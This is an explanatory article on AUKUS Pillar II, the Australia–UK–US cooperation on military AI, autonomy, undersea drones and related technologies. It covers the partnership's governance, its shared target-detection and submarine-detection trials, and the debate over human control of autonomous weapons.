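# AUKUS Pillar II: military cooperation on AI, autonomy and other advanced technologies between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States

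## What AUKUS Pillar II is, who runs it and what it is for

AUKUS is a security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States. Under Pillar I, the United States and the United Kingdom are helping Australia acquire nuclear-powered submarines with conventional weapons. Pillar II covers joint work on artificial intelligence (AI), undersea drones, hypersonic missiles, quantum sensors and other military technology, and on the rules for sharing it. Much of this work is secret, so outsiders know about it mostly from ministers' statements, a few public trials and testimony to parliaments.

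US President Joe Biden, Australian Prime Minister Scott Morrison and British Prime Minister Boris Johnson announced the partnership on 15 September 2021. Submarines took most of the attention, partly because Australia cancelled a A$90 billion contract for French ones at the same time. The technology programme got one short paragraph in the White House's *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (2021). The leaders promised "initial efforts" on cyber capabilities, AI, quantum technologies and "additional undersea capabilities", but gave no projects, dates or sums. Sir Stephen Lovegrove, Britain's national security adviser when AUKUS was announced, told MPs that the ideas were "relatively immature" in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025).

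### From four technologies to eight workstreams

The officials in charge of the technology work first met at the Pentagon on 9 December 2021, according to the UK Government's *Readout of AUKUS Joint Steering Group Meetings* (2021). They gave themselves until early 2022 to settle a programme and were already considering areas beyond the original four. On 5 April 2022 the leaders added four more, according to the White House fact sheet *Implementation of the Australia – United Kingdom – United States Partnership* (2022). This made eight workstreams, six on technologies and two on how the governments work. The definitions below draw on that fact sheet and on *AUKUS Pillar 2 (Advanced Capabilities)* (Nicastro, 2024), a background paper for the US Congress.

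| Workstream | Since | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Undersea capabilities | 2021 | Underwater systems other than crewed submarines, chiefly uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs), or submarine drones |
| Quantum technologies | 2021 | Devices that exploit quantum physics, at first for navigation and timing where GPS fails |
| AI and autonomy | 2021 | Software and self-directing machines that speed up military decisions and keep working under attack |
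| Advanced cyber | 2021 | Protection of military communications, operating systems and suppliers' networks |
| Hypersonic and counter-hypersonic capabilities | 2022 | Manoeuvrable weapons that fly at five times the speed of sound or faster, and defences against them |
| Electronic warfare | 2022 | Control of the electromagnetic spectrum: jamming, resisting jamming, and intercepting signals |
| Innovation | 2022 | Quicker routes from commercial technology to military use |
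| Information sharing | 2022 | Faster exchange of the sensitive information that the other workstreams need |

The eight areas were at different stages from the start. In April 2022 the undersea group had a named project and trials planned for 2023, and the quantum group had a three-year plan of experiments, while hypersonics had only a one-sentence promise to "accelerate development". Pillar II is also not strictly limited to these areas. Nicastro notes that in 2024 the governments also announced plans to pursue "long range fires" (long-range missiles and artillery) under it. The Australian Department of Defence now lists only the six technologies as Pillar II's priorities.

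### Who decides and who does the work

Security & Defence PLUS's *AUKUS Briefing Book* (2023) points out that no binding agreement covers AUKUS as a whole. The three governments signed a treaty on sharing naval nuclear information, which came into force in February 2022, but it supports the submarine program. They run Pillar II through political commitments and committees.

Leaders and defence ministers set the direction. The original design had three tiers below them. A Senior Officials Group of national security advisers reviewed progress. Two Joint Steering Groups, one for each pillar, supervised the work, and 17 working groups operated under them, nine for the submarines and eight for advanced capabilities.

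By late 2025 the names had changed slightly. Air Marshal Tim Jones, the British officer responsible for Pillar II, described the current arrangement in the House of Commons Defence Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) of 2 December. A trilateral "advanced capabilities executive group" sits above working groups in each of the six technology areas. A separate joint capability concepts board, which Jones chairs with an American and an Australian, contributes ideas. Much of the work seems to happen less formally. Jones said that the Royal Navy's lead on undersea work saw his counterparts in person three or four times a year, held a video call every six to eight weeks and emailed constantly, which Jones thought partly explained why the undersea work had gone well. He also said that all three partners saw room for firmer targets and proper measurement of results.

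A typical project starts with specialists in a working group, or with a military need that the concepts board passes down. Senior officials agree on a proposal, ministers endorse it, and national bodies then do the research, testing and buying. According to Nicastro, the likely bodies are the Defense Innovation Unit and the research agency DARPA in the United States, the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory in Britain, and the Defence Science and Technology Group in Australia. AUKUS has no procurement agency of its own, and no member can commit another's money.

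The weakness of this system is that everyone has to agree. The British government asked Lovegrove to review AUKUS in 2024 and later appointed him its special representative. He found "too many ideas in pillar 2 for my comfort" and recommended a much shorter list. By November 2025 British and Australian officials had settled on about four proposals, which he could not name because they were classified. The proposals were then held up in Washington while the Americans finished their own review. Lovegrove also wanted stronger trilateral governance. He said official-level groups had been less effective than they should have been over the previous year, and he was not sure whether the three leaders had recently discussed AUKUS together. In April 2026 the same parliamentary committee warned in its report *AUKUS* that political drift could derail the whole partnership.

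Pillar II has no common fund either, and each country pays for its part from its own defence budget. Australia pays through its Integrated Investment Program, the government's long-range plan for military equipment and facilities. Its defence department presents Pillar II as supporting the 2026 edition of that plan.

American budget papers contain some of the few available figures on Pillar II spending. Nicastro reports that for the 2024 fiscal year the Pentagon asked for $25 million for "AUKUS Innovation Initiatives" and Congress gave it half. Congress also added $14.7 million for AUKUS and coalition work at the Defense Innovation Unit. The next year's request was $79.8 million, of which $10 million was for a shared computing system that could handle several levels of classification and the rest was for new projects. These sums are tiny by Pentagon standards. They also leave a lot out, since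 money for work such as hypersonic missiles may sit in ordinary weapons budgets with no AUKUS label, so they don't show the total size of Pillar II.

### What the partners already had

Scientists from the three countries were working together long before 2021. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP) grew out of a 1957 declaration by the United States and Britain, and also includes Canada, Australia and New Zealand, the other members of the "Five Eyes" intelligence partnership. Through it, government laboratories exchange research and run joint experiments, some of which closely resemble Pillar II. In 2018, for example, TTCP researchers used shared software to control several countries' uncrewed vehicles in a trial at Jervis Bay in Australia.

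Most of what Pillar II adds to TTCP lies outside the science. TTCP is a network of researchers with no role in buying equipment. Pillar II has the backing of defence ministers, and Nicastro says it may include joint production and procurement as well as research. The partners have also changed their export laws to let approved users exchange most military technology without individual permits, which TTCP never brought about. But Pillar II has fewer members, as it does not include Canada and New Zealand, which belong to TTCP.

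### The official purpose

Australia's leaders gave the plainest reason for the technology work at the launch, writing in the Australian Government's *Prime Minister and Foreign Minister Joint Statement on AUKUS* that "the technological edge enjoyed by Australia and our partners is narrowing". The argument is that by pooling research, data and test ranges, the three countries should get better equipment sooner than any of them would alone, and their forces should find it easier to fight together. The second reason is deterrence, because an adversary that expects to face better-equipped and better-connected forces has less reason to start a war.

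The leaders named no adversary in 2021. Nicastro observes that formal American statements have generally stayed abstract since then. Individual politicians have been more direct. Kurt Campbell, then US deputy secretary of state, said in April 2024 that AUKUS capabilities had "enormous implications" for scenarios including a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. Rishi Sunak, as British prime minister, cited "China's growing assertiveness" when he explained the need for more attention to defence. But the British defence minister Luke Pollard told MPs in December 2025 that AUKUS was defensive and that its designers had no one nation in mind. This is hard to take literally, because the official statements are about the Indo-Pacific throughout, and no power there other than China is modernising its forces on a scale that would explain the effort.

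Britain also has a reason closer to home. Lovegrove told MPs that AUKUS matters more for deterring Russia in the Euro-Atlantic area than for any British role in the Pacific.

Each government has written the partnership into its defence plans. Australia's 2023 Defence Strategic Review called for fast work on selected Pillar II technologies and for a senior official whose only job would be to deliver them. The 2026 National Defence Strategy sets out current Australian policy, and the defence department says Pillar II supports its aim of strengthening the country's capacity to defend itself in a more dangerous world. In Britain, Pollard cited the 2025 Strategic Defence Review as proof of the government's support for AUKUS, which he said had only become more important.

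### Objections from China and South-East Asia

China objected to AUKUS on the first day, when Zhao Lijian, a foreign ministry spokesman, said it risked "severely damaging regional peace" and accused the three countries of a Cold War mentality. Chinese officials have also argued that transferring naval reactors to a country without nuclear weapons undermines the non-proliferation regime, a complaint that concerns only Pillar I. On Pillar II, they have mainly objected to its possible expansion. In April 2024, when the partners raised the idea of working with Japan, China criticised exclusive groupings and warned of an arms race.

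The partners answer the first charge by saying that AUKUS threatens nobody. Johnson told parliament in 2021 that it was not meant to be "adversarial towards any other power", and Pollard said much the same four years later. On the nuclear question, they cite their dealings with the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose director general reported in March 2022 that all three were committed to the highest non-proliferation standards. These answers have not changed Beijing's position, and probably could not, because the dispute is about whether the three countries should be arming against China at all.

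South-East Asian governments disagreed about AUKUS. Indonesia said in September 2021 that it was deeply concerned about a continuing arms race. Malaysia's prime minister feared that the pact would provoke other powers to act more aggressively, particularly in the South China Sea. The Philippine foreign secretary welcomed it as a way to restore the regional balance, and Singapore's prime minister hoped it would contribute to peace and stability. Australia sent its ambassador to ASEAN, the South-East Asian regional bloc, to explain that AUKUS was not a defence alliance and did not change Canberra's commitment to ASEAN.

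Those reactions were mostly about submarines. Pillar II raises a different problem for the region, which Nicolas Groffman, a lawyer at a defence firm, describes in *AUKUS, explained*. If AUKUS drones detected a suspicious ship near an undersea cable, a neighbouring coast guard might get the warning but not the sonar recording, the satellite track or the software's reasoning, because any of these could give away the sensor. Groffman proposes clear principles, which need not be fully public, on what outside partners may see and challenge. The Australian defence department's general reply to regional worries, that its investment is transparent and keeps Australia a reliable security partner, does not settle who gets the data.

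### Japan, South Korea, Canada and New Zealand

AUKUS still has three members. In April 2024 their defence ministers said they were considering cooperation with Japan on Pillar II projects. The first topic, which the leaders chose that September, was making Japanese and AUKUS maritime drones work together. The leaders also announced consultations with Canada, New Zealand and South Korea, citing each country's close defence ties with the three members, as GovCon Exec reported.

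Japan has gone furthest, taking part in a Pillar II trial in July 2025, though it is not a member of the pact. For the other three, the governments have announced talks but no joint project. New Zealand is the most divided over joining. Its government has been exploring the benefits since 2023, but the Labour Party, which began those discussions in office, turned against the idea in February 2024.

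The main argument for adding partners is that they, above all Japan and South Korea, would bring money, factories and skills. One argument against is that technology is more likely to leak when more countries share it. Some critics also fear a stronger Chinese reaction. A practical objection is that a fourth government would not have sped up agreement on the first flagship project, which took the existing three until 2026.

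### The Pentagon review of 2025

The American review that held up Lovegrove's proposals began in June 2025, a few months after Donald Trump returned to office. It alarmed London and Canberra because Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, was in charge. According to InDaily Queensland's *US signals shape of completed AUKUS review* (2025), Colby had said in 2024 that submarines were a scarce and critical commodity and that American yards could not build enough even for the US Navy. Selling some to Australia would make that shortage worse. Trump calmed the allies in October when he backed AUKUS at a meeting with the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese.

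The Pentagon announced on 4 December 2025 that it had finished its review of AUKUS and found ways to put the deal on the "strongest possible footing", according to Reuters' *US says Pentagon review sees opportunities to strengthen AUKUS submarine deal* (2025). It did not publish the review at the time. Breaking Defense's *Hegseth, counterparts praise AUKUS commitment after arrangement survives Pentagon review* (2025) reported that John Healey, the British defence secretary, called the result a "reboot".

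The review concentrated on submarines, and the visible change to Pillar II has been in its wording. When the three defence ministers met at the Pentagon a few days later, they discussed ways to speed up Pillar II projects, "with particular focus on near-term warfighting objectives", according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Joint Statement, AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting* (2025). The department has since adopted that phrase in its description of Pillar II's mission. The phrase suggests a preference for equipment that forces can use soon over longer-term research, though no public document shows that the review caused this.

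The first result came on 30 May 2026, when the ministers met in Singapore and announced a "signature project" to develop equipment for the three navies' undersea drones, with delivery from 2027 (Australian Submarine Agency, *AUKUS Defence Ministers' meeting held in Singapore*, 2026). The governments have not said whether the project was one of the four proposals on Lovegrove's list.

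## Shared AI models in drones and submarine-hunting aircraft

Most of Pillar II's public AI trials belong to one project, RAAIT, in which the three countries build AI models together and run them on each other's drones and robotic vehicles. In a written answer to the House of Commons on 10 June 2026, the British minister Luke Pollard said the project's aim was to carry out complex operations with AI and autonomous systems "with greater trust, operational effectiveness, and resilience". The partners' project agreement covers jointly developing the technology, testing how dependable it is, and making the three countries' systems work together.

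The defence ministry had told the House of Commons eight days earlier that the partners signed that agreement in 2024, so the first two trials came before it. The ministry also mentioned an "AUKUS AI Toolbox" for training, retraining and sharing models quickly. The partners have tested early versions of it.

### The first trial: Upavon, April 2023

The first trial shows what sharing a model means. A target-detection model is software that marks the objects it recognises, such as tanks, in pictures from a drone's camera. Developers train it on large numbers of labelled images, and it is unreliable on anything those images did not cover.

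According to the UK Ministry of Defence's *World first as UK hosts inaugural AUKUS AI and autonomy trial* (2023), British, American and Australian teams jointly developed and tested AI models, then loaded them onto different countries' drones. During the trial, the teams added new targets, retrained the models while the drones were in the air, and passed the updated versions to their partners, who could use them without repeating the work. Officials said the retraining happened "at the edge", meaning close to the action rather than in a distant data centre. This could be on a computer aboard the drone or a laptop beside the runway.

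The ministry listed two types of drone, the British Blue Bear Ghost and the Australian CT220, made by Boeing and Insitu. It named no American aircraft but said the swarm included American equipment. The ground vehicles were a Challenger 2 tank, a Warrior armoured vehicle, a Viking robotic vehicle, a hired Abbot self-propelled gun and an OT-90, an infantry carrier from the former Eastern Bloc. The Abbot and the OT-90 were presumably targets for the drones to find.

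More than 70 military staff, civilian officials and contractors took part in the trial, which Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) organised with the country's Defence AI Centre. The Americans came from the Air Force Research Laboratory, the Army's ground vehicle research centre and the Pentagon's research and engineering office, and the Australians from the Army and the Defence Science and Technology Group. The contractors were Blue Bear, Frazer-Nash Consultancy, Boeing and Insitu. The Australian Department of Defence (2023) described the mission as intelligence, surveillance and reconnaissance, and said government delegations watched on 28 April at Upavon Airfield, on the edge of Salisbury Plain.

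### From jamming to simulated strikes

The official accounts of the Upavon trial describe no attacks on the drones. In the next trial, TORVICE (Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment), Australian scientists tried to disrupt British and American robotic ground vehicles as they carried out missions such as scouting a route. The trial took place in late 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. The scientists used electronic warfare, lasers and interference with navigation signals such as GPS, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*. Some of the vehicles stood in for robotic missile launchers, but none carried weapons, according to U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024). Kimberly Sablon, the Pentagon official responsible for trusted AI, called the work "rigorous red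 teaming", which means attacking one's own system to find its faults. Neither government's account reports which attacks succeeded.

The trials first included strike at Project Convergence, a US Army-led exercise that Savage and Majumdar date to February and March 2024 in *AUKUS partners conduct AI-enabled UAV trials*. Several drones from each country flew in the same airspace, and a joint team retrained models and loaded them onto the aircraft, according to the UK Government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials*. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) reported that the models detected targets for simulated strikes.

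At Exercise Talisman Sabre in July 2025, the partners used the technology in the air, on land and at sea together. According to the Australian Department of Defence, they worked under a military headquarters to detect, disrupt and delay an amphibious landing at Shoalwater Bay in Queensland, again with simulated strikes. This was closer to a real operation than the earlier trials. The scenario was also pointed, since stopping troops from coming ashore would be the central task in a war over Taiwan.

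The trial on Salisbury Plain in March 2026 tested whether the three countries' systems could exchange data. It was part of the Army Warfighting Experiment, an annual British test of new equipment, and its main novelty was a shared command hub. The British Army's *Strength in swarms* (2026) explains that a British swarm sent what it found to a British server, which passed it straight to the American and Australian servers. The experiment lasted three weeks, the first two for preparation. The countries took turns to fly in the third week, so the trial did not test whether their swarms could fight side by side.

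Lance Corporal Kai Smith, an Australian drone operator in this trial, told the Australian Department of Defence (2026) that the team was using "a pretty simple AI software". Operators chose an area and launched up to six drones, compared with two in earlier exercises. The drones divided the area among themselves, scanned it and sent back pictures. People then confirmed or corrected what the models had identified, and the models got better at spotting targets among trees. It rained for almost the whole trial. A drone pilot from the Irish Guards told the British Army that feeding in images of battlefield objects was "a mammoth task".

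Progress towards regular use has been slower than ministers first intended. In December 2023 they aimed to bring RAAIT into national programs during 2024, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS Defense Ministers Meeting Joint Statement* (2023). In September 2024 they only welcomed plans to "explore the introduction" of such tools into operational units "in the coming years", according to the UK Government's *AUKUS statement* (2024). Eighteen months later, the models were still being used in an experiment, where an Australian colonel said that autonomous systems were "no longer experimental". The experiment's six drones on Salisbury Plain are weak evidence for that claim, though it may be true of drones in Ukraine.

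### Finding submarines by sound

The undersea workstream uses AI to help crews of the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that all three countries fly, find submarines. The aircraft hunts them partly by dropping sonobuoys into the sea, which radio back the sounds they pick up. The crew must separate a submarine's faint noise from that of ships, waves and animals, and many buoys together produce more sound than a few people can examine closely. The AUKUS models sort the sound and flag what may be a submarine. The partners also built the models to work with all three countries' buoys, so one country's aircraft can use data from another's buoys.

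British algorithms processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time in late 2023, according to the UK Government's *Dstl AI success with AUKUS* (2023). In September 2024, ministers said the partners had "demonstrated and deployed" common algorithms on the P-8A and planned to expand their use in 2025. The teams tested them again in March 2025 during the US Navy exercise Black Widow. The models first flew on an Australian P-8A that July during Talisman Sabre, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025).

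Britain supplied the algorithms for the first American test but has been slower to fly them itself. When an MP asked in June 2026 whether the Royal Air Force had used AI on its P-8s, Pollard (2026), in *Boeing P-8*, replied that there were plans to fly the algorithms "in the future" and that for now Britain was learning from the data its partners collected. "Deployed" in the ministers' 2024 statement therefore cannot mean that all three air forces were using the system. The Australian flight was also part of an exercise, not a routine patrol.

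### Missing error rates

Officials have claimed a "first" at almost every stage. The British account of Upavon lists two world firsts, retraining models in flight and exchanging models between AUKUS nations, though only the three AUKUS members could have achieved the second. In 2024 the UK Government called Project Convergence the first use of autonomy and AI sensing in "a real-time military environment", although the Upavon swarm had already tracked targets in real time. In June 2026 the defence ministry described Talisman Sabre 2025 as the "first-ever integration of AI-enabled autonomous systems".

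None of these announcements gives a detection rate, a false-alarm rate or a measured comparison with human operators. They show that the partners got something to work at least once, but not how well the retrained model at Upavon found the new targets or whether it could still find the old ones. Retraining sometimes makes a model worse at finding earlier targets. The Australian defence department says the P-8A models help crews find submarines faster than people could alone. That may well be right, but the department has not published how much faster, or how many contacts the models miss.

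False alarms matter a great deal here because submarines are rare. In an invented example, a model examines 10,000 stretches of sound, ten of which contain a submarine. If it catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest, the crew gets about 109 alerts, of which about 100 are false. A model with high measured accuracy can therefore still waste a crew's time and sonobuoys. The real system may do much better or worse than this example.

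Governments have a decent reason to keep quiet about submarine detection, since published figures would help an enemy captain work out where to hide. David Nockels, the official who leads Pillar II in Australia, complained in the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS (Advanced Capabilities) Webinar* (2026) that because so much of Pillar II is classified, critics think it has delivered nothing. The case for secrecy is weaker for the early drone trials, since a government could publish how often a model recognised a hired Abbot gun in a field without revealing much.

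### What the partners promise about human control

The partners say that people make the decisions. Wing Commander Kate Conroy, who leads on responsible AI at an Australian air force innovation unit, said of the P-8A trial that "AI is a helper, not a decider". For the drones, the UK Government promises "context-appropriate meaningful human control". All three governments say they will use AI safely and responsibly and follow international law.

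Conroy's description fits the patrol aircraft well. The model identifies possible submarine locations, and a trained crew can listen to the same sound and disagree before anyone considers firing a torpedo. Human control over a drone swarm is harder to define. An operator who has a few seconds to approve a target that software has picked from a blurred image is formally in charge but may have little basis for rejecting it. The term "context-appropriate" sensibly lets the required amount of control vary with the weapon and the situation, but it also makes the promise difficult to check.

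The three countries share these phrases, but each has its own rules. The British wording follows a 2022 defence ministry policy that requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Australia said at United Nations talks in 2019 that it relies on a series of controls, from design and legal review through training to the orders for a particular mission.

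The U.S. Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), sets out American policy. It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Designers must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Judgment is a looser standard than control, because a commander can exercise judgment in launching a weapon that nobody can then recall. Michael Horowitz, the Pentagon official who presented the 2023 version, told Breaking Defense that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

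The Trump administration has been reconsidering these rules. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. The Pentagon then took coercive measures against the AI company Anthropic, which had refused to drop safeguards against using its models for fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. On 5 June, Trump ordered an update of Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and annual reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline fell in early September, so the 2023 text may no longer be in force.

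The Pentagon also emphasises speed in its plans for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which Hegseth announced in September. Vincent (2026) reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that an internal memo sets 1 October 2027 as the date for the command's first operational capability.

A week after Trump's order, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth about the risks that a rapid update to the rules would pose to American troops and their partners. Gallego (2026) asked what would protect them if the new rules shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to exercise judgment over force. The Office of Senator Gallego (2026) lists among his concerns friendly fire and whether the Pentagon had briefed allies on the fielding of autonomous weapons. Britain and Australia could keep their own rules whatever the United States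 decides. But a detection model they helped train could end up in a weapon governed by looser American rules, and no public AUKUS document explains what would happen then.

### Campaigners' objections

The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that many organisations want lethal autonomous weapons to be regulated internationally or banned, mainly on ethical grounds. Their campaign is much broader than AUKUS. They argue that a machine cannot understand what it means to take a life, and that when it kills the wrong person it may be impossible to hold anyone responsible. They also fear an arms race in which each country removes human checks because it expects its rivals to.

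The partners can fairly answer that their trials have been nothing like this. The TORVICE vehicles were unarmed, the strikes at Project Convergence and Talisman Sabre were simulated, and the P-8A model is an advisory tool for the crew. Their best reply about the arms race is that holding back would not stop Russia or China from building such weapons, and would leave Australian, British and American soldiers worse protected.

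The first answer is reasonable, but it depends on current policy staying in place. Some weapons can already operate fully autonomously and count as semi-autonomous only because doctrine requires a person to approve the target, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*. Once a model can find targets reliably enough for a person to approve them, removing the person may be a small technical step.

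There is also strong military pressure to take that step. The British Army points out that enemies in Ukraine have become good at jamming the signals between drones and their pilots, and that AI-powered swarms can help get around this. But a person would use the same signals to approve or stop an attack, so if they are lost, human control has to come from rules that people set before launch. The soldiers on Salisbury Plain worked on this problem, and agreeing such rules among three countries was a key part of the experiment. They compared setting the rules to giving a soldier orders. Campaigners would object that a soldier can recognise a surrender or a school bus that their orders did not cover, and it is hard to see how six drones with simple software could do the same.

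The three countries could not end the arms race by themselves, which is an argument for negotiating limits with rivals. Their inability to do so does not show that faster development makes anyone safer.

### Escalation, uneven data and certification

Gerald Mako, a researcher affiliated with Cambridge University, supports the technology but thinks the partners are neglecting its risks. In *AI, Autonomous Weapons, and Escalation Risks in AUKUS Pillar II*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Mako responds to the signature project on equipment for undersea drones. An autonomous system in disputed waters might misread a signal or provoke a response from another machine, and the situation could escalate faster than people can react. Afterwards, it might be hard to tell whether the incident was a deliberate act, an accident or a software error. The danger is greatest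 around undersea cables and pipelines, where states already harass each other without open war.

Because a drone has no crew, a government that loses one has less reason to retaliate than if it had lost a submarine with a hundred people aboard. Better information about what is happening underwater could also prevent some mistakes. But the absence of a crew reduces the reason to retaliate only when a drone is attacked, not when a drone makes a mistake that endangers people on the other side.

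Mako also worries that two countries' systems could behave differently in the same conditions, because much of the data the models need is classified or incomplete and the partners may not share it evenly. The partners have a better answer to this concern: Sablon said after Project Convergence that they were no longer training AI "based solely on US operational data", and on Salisbury Plain the partners pooled training images. Sharing the finished model also helps, since identical software should produce much the same result from the same input. But the inputs will still differ if one country has better sensors or secret intelligence, and the most sensitive undersea data is probably the hardest to share.

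The third complaint is about certification, the process by which a military determines that software is safe to use. The three countries certify autonomous systems differently, and developers may update AI components faster than anyone can check them. The United States Studies Centre's *A menu of AI and autonomy options for AUKUS Pillar II* credits the governments with vital work on aligning their certification settings, but that is a general statement, and Mako's concern is with software that changes often. Retraining in flight, the main achievement claimed from Upavon, makes the problem worse, because the retrained model differs from the one that passed the tests and the team may already have sent it to the other two countries.

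Mako wants the partners to agree in advance when an autonomous system may act without direct human oversight, and to set up a rapid channel for use after an incident. Mako also wants Australia's military to write down the points at which a person must intervene, have independent reviewers check high-risk systems before they enter service, and test those systems with poor communications and ambiguous contacts. Mako suggests that Australia lead regional talks on notifying neighbours and reporting incidents. The partners have already tried some of this, with the jamming at TORVICE and the discussions held on Salisbury Plain about rules. The first deliveries of the new undersea equipment are due in 2027, which leaves little time to put the other recommendations in place.

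## Undersea drones, hypersonics, quantum, electronic warfare and cyber

The equipment due in 2027 is for uncrewed undersea vehicles (UUVs), the part of Pillar II with the clearest plan for hardware that all three navies can use. These drones are much harder to control than aerial drones, and the partners have tried to get around that problem in many of their trials.

### Why it is hard to control a drone under water

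Aerial drones are controlled by radio and usually find their position using GPS, but seawater absorbs radio waves, and a GPS signal fades out within centimetres of the surface. Very low frequency radio reaches deeper, but it needs enormous transmitters on shore and carries little more than short text messages. Sound travels much further underwater, so submerged vehicles communicate mostly through acoustic modems, which turn data into sound and back.

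But sound travels at only about 1,500 metres a second in the sea, so an operator 10 kilometres from a drone waits more than 13 seconds for a reply. Acoustic links also carry very little data. At 1,000 bits a second, a plausible rate over several kilometres, a one-megabyte photograph would take more than two hours to send. Echoes from the surface and the seabed blur the signal, layers of warmer and colder water bend it (sometimes away from the receiver), and an enemy may hear it.

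Operators cannot steer a distant submerged drone from moment to moment, so they send a short instruction, such as an area to search, and the drone's software carries it out. A relay can pick up an acoustic message and pass it on. The Australian Department of Defence (2026) reported that the partners used an Australian relay, Rock Lobster, off Hawaii in July 2026 to show that Australian and American acoustic equipment could work together.

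Working with allies adds a compatibility problem, because modems from different makers may use different signals and drones often come with their own control stations. The partners' 2024 trials included software-defined modems, according to Naval Today's *AUKUS partners test underwater autonomous systems*. Engineers can change their signals without replacing the hardware. Common control software lets operators command several types of vehicle from one program. A shared approach to this software was one of the partners' main aims for 2026, according to the Royal Navy's *AUKUS nations to build on last year's successes* (2026). The partners also planned a simulated environment for testing the software.

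### Maritime Big Play

The partners try out these links in Maritime Big Play, a series of exercises with uncrewed maritime systems. According to the Australian Department of Defence, in October 2024 operators in the United States controlled vehicles near Jervis Bay, on Australia's east coast, while operators at Jervis Bay controlled vehicles off the American coast. This was a good test of the control software. Sending signals across the Pacific is probably easier than sending them the last few kilometres under water, since satellites and cables routinely carry signals across the ocean.

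At Jervis Bay on 16 and 17 July 2025, during Exercise Talisman Sabre, the AUKUS partners used sound to send tasks to a large uncrewed underwater vehicle so that it did not have to surface for orders. Japan, which had previously only observed, also took part, according to *Japan's participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025).

During Talisman Sabre, personnel in Australia also controlled the Royal Navy's experimental extra-large UUV, Excalibur, which stayed in British waters throughout the demonstration. The first announcement, by the Australian Department of Defence (2025), was easy to misread because it mentioned only the last step, when Australia transferred control "back to the UK". The Royal Navy later confirmed where the vehicle and its operators were, and the Australian official David Nockels gave the same account in an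 Australian Department of Defence webinar.

The exercise on Australia's east coast in late 2025 was the most complex so far, according to Nockels. It brought together more than 200 military staff, scientists and company employees, who tested about 30 systems and adapted them as they went. An Australian attack drone, the OWL-B, struck a target at long range. The team also tested new payloads on Speartooth, a large UUV made by the Australian company C2 Robotics, according to the Australian Department of Defence's *Defence tests cutting edge autonomous capabilities during AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). Participants had also shown 30 systems a year earlier, according to Majumdar's *AUKUS partners test unmanned maritime systems, associated technologies*. The 2025 exercise was therefore not obviously larger, and any progress must have been in what the systems could do together.

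Related trials focus on the seabed, where the partners want to protect cables and pipelines. For two weeks during Talisman Sabre, a British-led team worked from the Australian support ship *Guidance* and completed more than 17 missions with remotely operated vehicles (Royal Navy, 2025). It was the first time a staff at sea had commanded a three-nation seabed group. In a 2026 exercise, British specialists used Australian equipment when they needed it (Royal Navy, 2026). This modest achievement is useful because a navy that loses or breaks a drone far from home could borrow a replacement.

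Maritime Big Play moved to San Diego from 5 to 25 October 2026. The partners tested crewed and uncrewed systems for anti-submarine warfare, lethality, resupply under threat, and seabed warfare. Britain led the anti-submarine work and brought 13 uncrewed surface vessels, four underwater gliders and two targets, according to *UK to lead sensor work for UUVs under AUKUS partnership* (Felstead, 2026). A glider is a slow drone that sinks and rises by changing its buoyancy, and its wings turn this movement into forward motion. It needs very little power, so it can stay at sea for months.

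Two British companies at San Diego showed ways to deal with the communication problem. SEA's software uses data about the local sea to predict how well acoustic links will perform. DAS's program lets a group of underwater drones divide up tasks with less direction from a command centre, so they can carry on when links fail, according to Newsroom America's *UK Defence Firms Showcase Underwater Tech at AUKUS Maritime Big Play* (2026). DAS's approach leaves more decisions to the drones, but it looks more promising for a war, in which an enemy would try to interfere with communications.

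The official accounts of these exercises leave out how often acoustic messages got through and how many of the practice submarines the drones found, so it is unclear how well these systems would work against an enemy.

### The signature project

The signature project the defence ministers announced in May 2026 covers payloads and enabling systems for UUVs. A payload is what a drone carries to do its task, such as a sensor or weapon. Enabling systems help drones share information and work with other vehicles and crews.

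The UK government's *AUKUS Pillar II fact sheet* (2026) sets out two phases. In the first, each country develops payloads for a different type of effect, so one might work on finding submarines and another on laying mines. The partners can then buy one another's payloads and fit them to their own drones, with deliveries starting in 2027. In the second, they will develop and produce payloads together, including a more advanced generation.

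Nockels told the June webinar that Australia would choose payloads already under consideration for its national programme and use its existing suppliers. This is sensible if the partners want to meet the 2027 date, but it also means Australia might well have built some of the first "AUKUS" payloads anyway. At this stage, Pillar II's contribution is to let Britain and the United States use them too.

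To carry interchangeable payloads, an undersea drone has to connect physically to each one, supply it with the right power, exchange data with it and stay level in the water. If the drone drops a heavy mine, it becomes lighter and will rise unless it takes on water.

The British and American navies tested one such combination on 13 September 2026, when Excalibur launched an inert American Mk 48 torpedo on a range in Scotland. The main purpose was to prove the connection between the weapon and the drone, according to *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026). The launch did not show that Excalibur could find and attack a ship or submarine by itself. The partners would find it difficult to keep their promises about human control with an armed drone that can receive only slow, unreliable messages.

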